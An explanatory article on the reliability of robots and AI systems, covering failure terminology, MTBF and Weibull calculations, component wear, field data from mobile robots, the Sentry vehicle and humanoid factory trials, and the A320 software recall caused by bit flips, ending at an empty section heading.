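# Why robots and AI systems fail, and why they need maintenance and human supervision

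## What does it mean for a machine to fail?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under computer control. An AI system is software whose behaviour comes largely from training on data. It may control a robot, or it may run on a server and only answer questions. Both fail, mostly for ordinary reasons. Parts wear out, programmers make mistakes, trained models handle some inputs badly, and components that work on their own interact in ways nobody planned.

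Reliability engineering studies such failures, using mathematics older than either kind of machine. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that mathematics began with nineteenth-century insurers who had to price cover for ships and lives. Roboticists adopted it late. In *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu (2005) called mobile robots "notoriously unreliable" and noted that robot designers had made little use of reliability engineers' existing methods. In *Planning to Fail*, Stancliff (2009) wrote that most mobile robots still needed careful attention from students or engineers before a brief demonstration. The few very reliable ones, such as NASA's planetary explorers, were very expensive.

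### From fault to failure

Computer engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. They usually define the terms much as Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues did in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state of the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or suspected cause of an error.

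Suppose a robot arm lifts metal castings off a conveyor and sets them in a tray. Each joint has an encoder, a sensor that tracks the joint's angle by counting marks on a disc. Wear has rubbed out some marks over a small arc of the elbow's disc. The damaged disc is the fault. As long as the elbow stays clear of that arc, the fault is dormant. The arm works normally, and any test confined to those angles will find nothing wrong. Then a new job swings the elbow through the worn arc. The encoder misses some marks, so the controller's value for the elbow angle is two degrees off. That wrong value is the error, and the fault is now active. With a metre of arm beyond the elbow, two degrees puts the gripper about 35 millimetres from where it should be. The robot fails only when the gripper closes on the edge of the casting and drops it.

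If the arm had passed its reference position and reset the count before the next grasp, the error would have had no effect and nobody would have noticed it. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never show up in a system's outward behaviour, so a log with no failures is weak evidence that a machine has no faults. Engineers can therefore prevent a failure either by removing the fault or by catching the error before it affects what the machine does, for instance by comparing the encoder with another sensor.

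Which event counts as the failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. For the encoder's manufacturer, the miscount is already a failure of its product, while the factory may see even the dropped casting as only the cause of a jammed conveyor. A failure can also be partial, as when an arm slows to half speed but keeps working. A machine can even fail while following its written specification exactly, because Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when the specification misdescribed the job.

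Engineering fields define "fault" and "failure" differently. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a failure as an event that results in a fault. This is roughly the reverse of the order used in computing, where a fault can lead to a failure. The computing order suits machines that run on software better, since a programming mistake can sit in a product for years before anything stops working.

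### Random failures and systematic faults

The worn encoder is an example of what engineers call a random hardware failure. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related control systems, defines this as a failure that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware, as Lundteigen and Rausand report in *Failures and Failure Classification*. The encoder's failure had a cause, since friction ruined the disc. It was random in the sense that nobody can say which of a thousand identical encoders will fail next, although a good engineer can estimate how many will fail this year.

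Now suppose that the encoder is perfect, but the control program uses the wrong constant to convert its counts into degrees whenever the arm carries one particular gripper. Although no part has degraded, every robot with that program and gripper, even a brand-new one, will miss and drop the casting every time. This is a systematic fault. Electropedia's entry for *systematic failure* (2014) defines the resulting failure as one tied "in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. An engineer can reproduce a systematic failure at will by recreating its conditions, according to *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, the drilling industry's glossary.

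This distinction affects how to read every number that follows. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the functional-safety consultancy exida, recounts how standards committees decided to include random failures in failure-rate calculations but not systematic ones. A robot's calculated failure rate therefore normally covers broken parts but not the designers' mistakes.

### Reliability, capability and safety

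Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Expressed as a number, it is the probability of doing so. The "time" can be measured in operating cycles or distance travelled instead of clock time, provided the engineer states the unit.

Capability is what a system can do at all, or does on average. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that benchmark accuracy measures only this. In a hypothetical case, one AI system solves the same nine tasks out of ten on every attempt and always fails the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Both average 90% on a benchmark. But if every task is run five times, the first system succeeds on all five attempts for 90% of the tasks, and the second for only 59% (0.9 to the fifth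 power). Users can learn not to give the first system the task it cannot do, but they can't avoid the second system's failures this way. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often all of a set of repeated attempts succeed.

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A factory robot that stops whenever anyone switches it on is safe, at least where stopping does no harm, but it is useless. A metal press that closes on schedule ten million times is very reliable, but without a guard it is unsafe because it will also close on a hand. Pan and colleagues count an AI system's behaviour as reliable when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and declines to answer or passes the case to a person. That seems right, but needless refusals must also count against a system, because one that declined everything would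 otherwise score perfectly.

### Failure rate and MTBF

The failure rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that a working machine will fail in the next short interval. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which applies to one instant and can change the next. One can estimate it by dividing the number of failures by the total operating time of the surviving machines. If 1,000 actuators (the motor units that drive a robot's joints) are running at the start of a 720-hour month and 36 fail during it, the rate is about 36 / (1,000 × 720), or 0.00005 per hour.

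For machines that people repair and put back to work, the more familiar figure is the mean time between failures, or MTBF. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015) describes the usual estimate as total operating time divided by the number of failures. The actuators above ran for about 720,000 hours in total and failed 36 times, so their MTBF is about 20,000 hours, which is 1/λ. The test lasted a month, so no single actuator ran for 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, during it.

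If the failure rate stays constant, reliability follows from it in one step. In each short interval the same fraction of the survivors fails, so the surviving share shrinks in proportion to itself, and the result is exponential decay:

R(t) = exp(−λt)

Here R(t) is the probability that a unit runs without failure until time t. Setting t equal to the MTBF gives exp(−1), or about 0.37, so only about 37% of units with an MTBF of 20,000 hours last that long. People commonly misread the figure as a promise that a typical unit will last 20,000 hours. NIST's *Exponential* gives the median as 0.693/λ, which is lower than the mean, so half of these actuators will have failed by about 13,900 hours.

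The constant failure rate is a strong assumption. Adams points out in *Inherent Availability and Reliability with Constant Failure and Repair Rates* that, under this assumption, the time to the next failure does not depend on how long the item has already run. That fits failures from random outside shocks, but it fits bearings and gears poorly because their failure rate rises as they wear. The National Research Council cautions that the usual calculation treats a repaired machine as good as new, although replacing one part among many may leave it about as bad as it was before. The Council also holds that no machine has a single true MTBF, because reliability varies with the load, the surroundings and the pattern of use.

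### A robot with thirty actuators

Most machines need many parts to work at once. If the parts fail independently and the machine stops when any one fails, its reliability is the product of theirs. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces this rule to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War. Engineers sometimes call it Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, although the handbook credits the underlying theory to Eric Pieruschka.

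A hypothetical humanoid robot has 30 essential actuators, each with a constant failure rate and an MTBF of 20,000 hours. Multiplying their exponential survival probabilities adds their failure rates, so the set has a rate of 30/20,000 = 0.0015 failures per hour. Its MTBF is 20,000/30, or about 667 hours, roughly four weeks of continuous work.

| Running time | One actuator still working | All 30 still working |
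|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 99.96% | 98.8% |
| 100 hours | 99.5% | 86.1% |
| 667 hours | 96.7% | 36.8% |
| 2,000 hours | 90.5% | 5.0% |

Two thousand hours is roughly a working year of single shifts. If each of a robot's 30 actuators has a 90% chance of getting through that year without failing, the robot has only about a 5% chance of getting through it without an actuator failure. The owner of a hundred of these robots, all running, should expect an actuator failure about every seven hours. For the full set of actuators in one robot to have a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 20,000 hours, each actuator would need an MTBF of 600,000 hours.

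These figures leave out batteries, wiring, sensors, computers and every systematic fault, so a real robot with such actuators would presumably be less reliable. However, the formula also assumes that parts fail independently, which usually makes the calculated reliability too low when all the parts must work. For example, a voltage spike that burns out six actuators together causes one breakdown, but the formula counts six. With backup parts, the same spike makes the calculated reliability far too high. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents (systems where a model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through software tools) tended to fail together when they ran on the same model, and they advise against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence.

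How much a breakdown costs depends on how long the repair takes. Availability, the share of time a machine is fit for use, is in the long run

MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

With a repair time of eight hours, the 30-actuator robot is available 98.8% of the time. If each repair requires a two-week wait for a spare part, availability drops to about two-thirds, although the robot is as reliable as before. A machine can also be available almost all the time and still be very unreliable. A controller that crashes once an hour on average and restarts in one second is available 99.97% of the time, but its chance of finishing a ten-hour job without interruption is about one in 22,000.

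### What a reliability claim needs

Pan and colleagues require a claim such as "This robot has an MTBF of 667 hours" to come with a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the conditions for which the claim is made) and documented evidence. Without these, nobody can check the claim. The Department of Defense's handbook, in its guidance on specifying reliability, had already called for conditions of use, a measure of time, a clear definition of failure and a method of demonstration.

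Pan and colleagues' own data on self-driving cars show how much a claim about failure depends on how failure is defined. Companies testing such cars in California reported "disengagements", or occasions when a car left autonomous mode. They analyse 479 disengagements from four companies' tests on public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is not a crash, and a count of crashes over the same miles would support a quite different claim. The count also means little without the distance driven, because Pan and colleagues found that the companies ranked differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile. The records cover only public-road testing in one state, so the rates do not by themselves carry over to other roads.

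For AI systems, the evidence also goes out of date quickly. Engineers' tests of a motor still apply while its design stays the same, but a software agent may get a new model, new instructions or a new tool within a week. Pan and colleagues hold that every such change requires new tests of whatever it affects. A company that releases updates every few days will find this expensive, but it is hard to see how else its claims could describe the system people are using.

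### The layers that can fail

A fault in any layer of the machine could have made it drop the casting. The worn encoder was a hardware fault, and the wrong constant was a software fault. A trained vision model might have located the casting incorrectly because sunlight from a new window caused glare that was absent from its training images. Or the equipment might have worked as designed, and the casting dropped because a manager had cancelled the monthly encoder check or a technician had loaded the settings for last year's gripper.

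Pan and colleagues divide AI failures differently, into four levels. One covers faults in the model, its data and its infrastructure. The other three cover what happens once the parts are working together: an agent's cycle of checking and acting, its conduct within the limits of its authority, and the network and governance around it. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet none of the components appears to have failed when examined separately.

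People are part of the system in this sense, and they also stop failures from spreading. Avižienis and colleagues observe that one can treat repair as a form of fault tolerance in a larger system that includes both the machine and the people who repair it. If that larger system is a factory, a stopped arm is an internal error, and a technician who gets it running before the next delivery is due keeps the error from becoming a failure of the factory.

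## Why do robots break down, and how often?

The calculation for the 30-actuator robot left out aging, which affects actuators as well as the cables, batteries and sensors around them. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, lists joint wear, cable fatigue, failing seals and a finite number of battery charges among the limits on how long such a robot can keep working. Most of these processes are slow, and many robots become less accurate before they stop working.

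### How the parts wear out

An electric motor works best at high speed and low torque (turning force), but a robot's joint has to turn slowly and push hard, so most joints contain a gearbox. A film of grease keeps the gear teeth apart. Under heavy load the film gets so thin that high spots on the metal touch, and each contact rubs off tiny particles. These stay in the grease and grind away more metal. A cracked seal speeds up the wear by letting grease out and dust in. As the teeth get thinner, a gap called backlash opens between them, and the joint can move slightly while the motor stands still. A tenth of a degree of backlash at the shoulder lets a gripper one metre away move by about 1.7 millimetres. If the joint's only encoder (position sensor) is on the motor's side of the gearbox, the controller can't detect that movement. Whenever the joint reverses, the teeth cross the gap and strike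 the other side, which wears them further.

Metal can also break under a load it has already carried thousands of times, which is called fatigue. A crack starts at a weak point, such as a scratch, a sharp corner or a bolt hole. Each time the load returns, the crack grows a little and the intact metal around it has to carry more. The robot may behave normally for months before the remaining metal snaps.

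Robots build up load cycles quickly. Many arms use a strain wave gear, in which an oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup and bends the cup twice per turn. With the motor at 2,000 revolutions per minute, the cup bends 240,000 times an hour and passes ten million bends in 42 hours. Designers therefore keep the normal stress in the cup below the level at which cracks start in that steel. A collision or a fall can push the stress above that level. Steady overloading also shortens the life of parts. By the standard formula for ball bearings, doubling the load cuts the expected life to one-eighth.

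Cables that run through moving joints suffer from fatigue too. A flexible copper conductor is a bundle of fine strands. Bending stretches the strands on the outside of the curve, repeated bending hardens the copper, and the strands crack one after another. The remaining strands carry more current and get hotter. After the last strand breaks, the broken ends may still touch when the joint is straight. The signal then drops out only in some positions, so a technician who tests the parked robot finds nothing wrong.

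Connector faults can disappear in the same way. Vibration rubs the two contacts against each other, a few thousandths of a millimetre at a time, and eventually wears through their plating. The exposed metal oxidises, forming a layer that conducts badly. Unplugging the connector and plugging it back in scrapes off this layer, so the robot works again until more oxide forms.

Motors fail mostly from heat. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current in its windings, but the heat rises with the square of the current, so twice the torque produces about four times the heat. A robot that holds a box at arm's length does no mechanical work, but its shoulder motor still draws current and heats up. Copper's resistance also rises as it gets hotter, which adds more heat. If this goes on, the varnish that insulates the windings becomes brittle and cracks, and the motor short-circuits. Most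 controllers cut the power before that point, so the robot usually just has to stop and cool down. According to *Physical AI* (2026), researchers on the ASAP humanoid project reported overheating and damaged robots while collecting data on very dynamic movements.

In a lithium-ion battery, side reactions gradually use up some of the lithium that carries the charge and leave a film on the electrodes. As a result, the battery stores less energy and its internal resistance rises. A robot that runs for three hours on a charge needs two recharges to complete eight hours of work. Once the battery has lost a little over a tenth of its capacity, the robot needs three. The higher resistance can also make the robot fail suddenly. When the robot lunges to keep its balance, the motors draw a large current, the voltage dips, and the computer may restart even though the battery gauge showed plenty of charge.

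Sensors can give wrong readings without breaking. Oil mist on a lens blurs the edges of parts, and dust can block the light in an optical encoder. Cameras also lose their calibration. A robot uses stored numbers for the camera's position and direction to work out from an image where to move its hand. If someone knocks the camera half a degree out of line, an object one metre away appears almost nine millimetres from its true position. The hand will miss by about that much every time until someone recalibrates the camera.

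One kind of damage often speeds up another. A worn gearbox has more friction, so the motor draws more current and runs hotter, and the heat thins the grease. Some degradation also builds up within a single day. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) describes a game-playing robot whose hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of continuous running. Heat or drifting calibration seems a more likely cause than permanent wear, which would not reset overnight.

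The same paper attributes 11 of the robot's failures to hardware, such as imprecise gripping, and 9 to perception or reasoning. It suggests that mechanics becomes a dominant limit once perception is reasonably good. Twenty failures are too few to show that, because if the two kinds were equally likely, hardware would still account for 11 or more about 41% of the time.

### How failure rates change with age

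Engineers usually describe ageing with the Weibull distribution, named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull. It adds one number to the exponential formula:

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

R(t) is again the probability that a part survives to time t. The characteristic life, η, is the age by which about 63% of the parts have failed. The shape parameter, β, determines whether the failure rate rises or falls. The rate at age t is

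h(t) = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β−1)

so when a part's age doubles, its failure rate changes by a factor of 2^(β−1). With β equal to 1 that factor is 1. The rate is then constant, and the formula reduces to the exponential one, with η as the MTBF. The table shows three kinds of actuator, all with a characteristic life of 20,000 hours.

| Shape β | Failure rate when age doubles | Working at 2,000 hours | Working at 10,000 hours | Working at 30,000 hours |
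|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 72.9% | 49.3% | 29.4% |
| 1 | Stays the same | 90.5% | 60.7% | 22.3% |
| 3 | Quadruples | 99.9% | 88.2% | 3.4% |

A Weibull shape parameter below 1 usually points to manufacturing defects. If one robot in fifty leaves the factory with a badly soldered joint, most of the defective ones will fail in the first weeks. The failure rate among the remaining robots is then lower, although no individual robot has improved. A value near 1 fits failures whose causes affect old and new parts alike, such as voltage spikes. Wear and fatigue give values above 1.

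The shape matters a great deal to an owner. With a constant failure rate, the 30-actuator robot had only a 5% chance of getting through a 2,000-hour working year without an actuator failure, and that chance was the same every year. With actuators of shape 3, the chance is 97% in the first year. In the sixth year it is 6.5%, if all the original actuators are still working when the year starts. The mean lives of the two kinds are fairly close, at 20,000 and about 17,900 hours, so an owner who knows only the mean can't tell whether to expect trouble now or in five years.

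A complete robot can have early defects, random shocks and wear at once. Adding up their failure rates gives a curve that starts high, drops to a long flat stretch and then rises again. Engineers call this the bathtub curve. Firgelli's *Robot Mean Time Between Failures (MTBF) Calculator*, a page from an actuator supplier, recommends the constant-rate formula for the flat stretch and describes it as typically erring on the safe side. Outside that stretch, the formula can underestimate the failure rate. In the table, actuators with shape 0.5 fail at more than the constant rate for their first 5,000 hours, and those with shape 3 do so after about 11,500 hours. Not every part follows the bathtub curve. Studies of aircraft parts found six patterns of failure with age.

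A robot's failure rate depends on its operating conditions as well as its age. Stancliff and colleagues extended the mean-time-to-failure measure to include these conditions, so that designers could estimate a mobile robot's chance of completing a particular mission's tasks. Such estimates require records of how robots have failed, and few existed in 2005.

### Early field studies of mobile robots

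Many of the early records came from the University of South Florida. In *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, Carlson and Murphy (2003) followed 13 robots for two years, covering seven models from three manufacturers. The robots averaged 8 hours between failures and were available less than 50% of the time.

At 50% availability, the mean repair time equals the MTBF. The robots' availability was below 50%, so the average failure put a robot out of service for more than eight hours, including any wait for parts or a technician. If the failure rate was constant, a robot had about a 78% chance of completing a two-hour search without a failure.

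A year later, Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, reported on 15 robots over three years. The MTBF had risen to 24 hours, but availability was still only 54%. By the availability formula, the average failure put a robot out of service for about 20 hours. The robots failed a third as often as before, but they spent nearly as large a share of their time out of service because repairs took longer. This is a rough inference. Carlson and colleagues warned that the times between failures and the repair times varied so widely that their means did not reliably predict future failures.

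In *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, Carlson and Murphy (2005) compared ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) in search and rescue or military use, including the rescue effort at the World Trade Center. The mean time between failures (MTBF) in the field was 6 to 20 hours. In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) attributed the width of that range to what counted as a failure.

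The most common type of failure also differed between studies. In one, effectors, the parts that move a robot or act on its surroundings, caused half of the failures. In another, the control system caused 54%. Some common problems were not caused by wear. Radio links were too short in range or too slow for video, and manufacturers had designed and tested the robots for a narrow range of conditions. Technicians could repair many of the failures on site. Carlson put the share at two-thirds in two of the sources she examined. But in another study, 94% of the failures stopped the robot's task until someone repaired it.

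These figures are more than twenty years old and come from small robots used in rubble and on military test grounds, so they are a poor guide to how often a robot sold today will fail. But they show that repairing robots faster can matter as much as making them fail less often.

### The Sentry underwater vehicle

A newer and much longer record comes from Sentry, a deep-sea survey robot that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution operates. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports on 445 of its dives, the most recent from 2024. Sentry spent about 5,400 hours deployed and travelled over 12,000 kilometres in the period these reports cover.

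Thierauf and Scheutz counted any departure from the plan as a "failure event". 253 dives (56.9%) had none, 168 (37.8%) departed from the plan but completed the mission, and 24 (5.4%) were aborted. Although 43.1% of the dives had a failure event, about 95% of all dives achieved their main scientific aims. The robot's own software or its operators often resolved the problem.

Dive 510 is an example of a mild departure, in which nothing broke. Sentry was carrying a methane sensor attached to its recovery hook, and above 0.6 metres per second the lopsided drag made it hard to control. It surveyed every altitude it was supposed to, but on wandering tracks, and the operators limited its speed on later surveys.

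The operators wrote their reports as free text, and two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, classified them. The models agreed fully on 264 of 387 classifications (68%), and Thierauf and Scheutz settled the other 123 by hand. When the models disagreed about a dive's outcome, GPT-4o had classified it as a failure, and Claude had classified it as a success because the mission had recovered from its problem. The researchers counted these dives as failure events, which fits their definition. But they reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed, so they could have missed mistakes that both models made.

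The study does not report how often Sentry's hardware broke. The text refers readers to a table of outcomes for each cause's share, but the table does not include those figures. Thierauf and Scheutz write only that hardware was the most common cause and that no single cause accounted for a majority. The other causes were software, human mistakes or schedule changes, and environmental conditions such as bad weather.

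Sentry averaged one abort per 225 hours and one dive with a failure event per 28 hours. The second figure is a weak comparison with the land robots' 24-hour MTBF in 2004, despite being close to it, because a dive cut short by a storm would count against Sentry.

### Humanoid robots at work

Humanoid robots have shorter track records, and most of the numbers come from their manufacturers. One of the more detailed accounts is Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, which covers an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture. They ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and took an estimated 1.2 million steps.

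Figure describes the hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no count. The forearm failed most often, which packed three directions of movement into a small space that was hard to keep cool. A circuit board there passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure 03, the engineers removed that board and the moving cables and connected each wrist's motor controller directly to the main computer. That left fewer parts to flex, overheat or come loose.

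Figure aimed to load all three parts of a set correctly more than 99% of the time and to need no human interventions in a shift. It published no results for either goal, as Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) pointed out. At exactly 99%, about 300 of 30,000 loads would still have failed. Without a count of failures or interventions, nobody outside the company can calculate an MTBF. Assembly Magazine reported two robots, so each would have run for about 625 hours if they shared the work equally. That is long enough to expose a weak forearm, but probably too short to show how the main joints will age.

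In 2026 Figure broadcast a package-sorting test, which it had planned to run for eight hours and then extended. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* reports that the robots worked in rotation inside Figure's own building, where a conveyor kept returning the same packages to them. They occasionally misjudged a grip or dropped a bag. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that a robot that gets stuck can reset itself, and one with a fault can leave for maintenance while another takes its place. Such a workstation can run for 64 hours even if no single robot does, so the length of the run doesn't measure any robot's mean time between failures (MTBF).

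In March 2026 Lei Jun, the founder of the Chinese electronics and car maker Xiaomi, announced on WeChat that the company's humanoid robots had started "internships" in its car factories. EqualOcean reported on his article and wrote that the robots' mean time between failures (MTBF) was improving, but gave no figure. The robots placed self-tapping nuts into a fixture for three hours and, by Xiaomi's own account, succeeded 90.2% of the time (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The production line allowed 76 seconds per cycle. If a robot made one attempt per cycle, it made about 142 attempts and failed about 14 times, or about once every 13 minutes. A Xiaomi executive told CNBC that the robots "weren't doing an official job", according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*.

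By July, Xiaomi was reporting a 98% success rate on the nut task, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). At the same pace, the robot would fail about once every 63 minutes. But Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* noted that the company had not disclosed the cycle time, the uptime, the number of parts or how autonomously the robot worked.

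In November Xiaomi released a video of humanoids sorting car-interior panels and claimed that they had completed an eight-hour shift and corrected problems without human help. Citing the news site Electrek, Maxam (2026) noted in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* that the company gave neither a success rate nor a number of parts this time. The shift was longer than the one in March, but without those figures we can't tell whether the robots failed less often.

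Reports on other factory trials have similar gaps. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoids from Leju Robotics handled 60,000 parts in a year at a Chinese wheel-bearing plant, with a success rate above 98%. The article also reports that the robots' mean time between failures met requirements, without giving the time or the requirement. The robots ran for about 1,000 hours, which is almost certainly a total for the whole group, because 60,000 parts at 35 to 40 seconds each take roughly 600 hours. Each robot would then have run for only about two working weeks in the year.

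In Germany, a wheeled humanoid at a Siemens factory ran for more than eight hours and moved 60 containers an hour. Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* reports a pick-and-place success rate above 90%. At exactly 90%, a robot making 60 attempts an hour would fail six of them.

In 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Agibot livestreamed six humanoid robots working in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. Asianet Newsable, drawing partly on the Chinese site ITHome, reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, of which 683 were greetings to customers. Four performed adequately. The cleaning robot came upon a full rubbish bin on its route, wandered out of the shop and did not find its way back. The restocking robot was too slow and did not notice what needed replacing. Neither problem, as reported, involved a broken part. An engineer choosing a gearbox can ignore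 such failures, but a shop has to count them to know how often someone must step in.

*Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a robot-control model, proposes a way to measure reliability. The robot repeats a task for a fixed period, typically an hour, and the researchers record an intervention whenever it exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it. Reliability is how long the robot runs without an intervention. If companies reported humanoid trials this way, buyers could compare them more easily, provided the tasks and time limits were similar. However, an hour-long test is far too short to reveal wear.

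### Why industrial arms look so much better

*The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) reports that makers of industrial robot arms claim a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 40,000 to 100,000 hours. An arm running day and night would take more than eleven years to reach 100,000 hours. But an MTBF measured on new arms does not account for wear, so the figure could be correct even if every gearbox wore out in its eighth year.

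Sickler's own figures are for robot cells, which include the conveyors, sensors and tools around an arm. Citing research on more than 400 factories, he writes that a cell ran for an average of 87 minutes before stopping and was down 12% of the time. Something other than the robot caused four-fifths of the stops, and workers fixed three-quarters of those within 12 minutes. Of the robot's own problems, 45% were position errors, for instance after someone had bumped the equipment. Maintenance staff sometimes changed the robot's program to compensate, which created new faults. A quarter of the robot's problems were physical breakages.

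Sickler was president of a company that sold monitoring software for robots, so he had a commercial interest in showing that they stop often. His percentages are also hard to reconcile. If a fifth of all stops came from the robot and a quarter of those were mechanical breakages, a cell would have a broken robot about every 29 hours, which no factory would put up with. Perhaps some percentages refer to lost time instead of the number of stops, or some cells contained many robots. His more modest point, that a production line can stop often even if its robot arms rarely break, is still plausible.

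A list of the figures side by side shows how much depends on the definition of failure.

| Machine | What counts as a failure | Average time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms, makers' claims | Breakdown of the arm | 40,000 to 100,000 hours |
| Sentry | Aborted dive | About 225 hours |
| Sentry | Dive that departed from its plan | About 28 hours |
| 13 mobile robots, 2003 | Failure of the robot | 8 hours |
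| Industrial robot cells | Any stop of the cell | 87 minutes |
| Xiaomi humanoid, March 2026 | Unsuccessful attempt at the task | About 13 minutes |

The failures counted here differ in severity, so the figures can't be read as a ranking. A Xiaomi robot that misplaces a nut can pick up the next one, whereas a broken arm may need a new gearbox. The humanoids would look far better if the figures counted only breakdowns, but none of these companies has published those numbers.

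Humanoids and industrial arms also do very different jobs. When BMW's plant used both on the same task, the humanoid had to find parts in racks and bins, carry them and place them to within five millimetres. Industrial arms then welded the parts, which a fixture held in a known position. An industrial arm is bolted to the floor, draws its power from the mains and repeats the same path with the same load, so engineers can work out the stress on each joint in advance and choose suitable gears and bearings. A humanoid carries its own battery, and its loads vary. *Humanoid Factors* adds that designers must allow for people who lean on the robot, grab it for support or push it by accident.

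A humanoid would fail more often than a robot arm, even with equally good joints in equally good conditions, because it has more joints. If an arm with six joints has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 40,000 hours, and only its joints ever fail, then a humanoid with thirty joints of the same quality would have an MTBF of 8,000 hours, before counting failures from its battery, its hands or any falls.

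## Why do computers and their programs fail?

A robot with perfect joints can still fail if its computer fails. A complete breakdown is easy to notice, but some hardware faults are harder to find because the computer keeps running and produces wrong numbers. Programs can also contain systematic faults, which are present in every copy.

### Flipped bits

A computer stores a number as a row of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Cosmic rays that strike the atmosphere produce showers of neutrons and other particles. A particle that hits a chip can release enough electric charge to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It leaves the chip undamaged, and the wrong value lasts only until the computer corrects or overwrites it.

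The harm depends largely on which bit flips. Suppose a robot stores its elbow angle in hundredths of a degree, so that 45 degrees is 4,500. Flipping the lowest bit gives 4,501, a change too small to matter. Flipping the bit worth 8,192 gives 12,692, which the controller reads as an elbow angle of almost 127 degrees.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the computer find and correct a flipped bit. Airliners typically use such memory, but Daniels (2026) points out in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that it does not protect values inside the processor. Aircraft designers therefore rely mainly on several computers that do the same calculation and compare results. As an extra precaution, Daniels and his colleagues wrote landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of every critical value and repaired any copy that disagreed with the other two.

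Upsets are probably common at cruising altitude. According to SIDC's *Single event upset*, they could reach about 60 per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory during a solar storm in November 2025. The University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) puts the storm's peak radiation at almost ten times the normal level. If upsets rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate is about six per hour per gigabyte. A thousand airborne computers with one megabyte each would then have about six upsets an hour in total. Almost all upsets must be harmless, or airliners would malfunction every day.

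### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board records. According to a preliminary notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The notice adds that the dive probably happened as control switched between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. JetBlue's service report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified the second ELAC as the cause.

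Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data that the flight controls need. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 jets were potentially affected. Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), identified a weakness in one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 US-registered aircraft might need the change, and that it would take three hours' work on each.

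Investigators have not established the cause. Airbus blamed intense solar radiation, which puzzled the Surrey researchers because radiation on the day of the flight was normal for that altitude. An ordinary cosmic ray could still have flipped a bit. In July 2026, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, still called the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" in its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, but he calls this a guess.

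If Airbus is right, the dive required both a random upset and a systematic fault. The particle would have hit one aircraft, but every aircraft with L104 was vulnerable. Earlier software versions on the same type of computer were not, so the flipped bit alone would not explain the dive. Airbus had designed the update to protect against loss of control in flight, according to the headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

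### Chips that miscalculate

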